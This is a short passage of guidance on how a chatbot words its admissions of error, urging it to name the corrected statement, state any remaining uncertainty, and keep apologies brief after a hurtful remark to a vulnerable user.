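The wording of an admission also matters, though advice on it rests more on judgement than on measurement. In a useful admission, the chatbot identifies its earlier statement, says what replaces it, and tells the user if anything remains uncertain. After a hurtful remark, a brief acknowledgement is probably better than an explanation. A long apology would make the conversation about the chatbot, and a user who has just spent her first evening alone should not have to reassure it.
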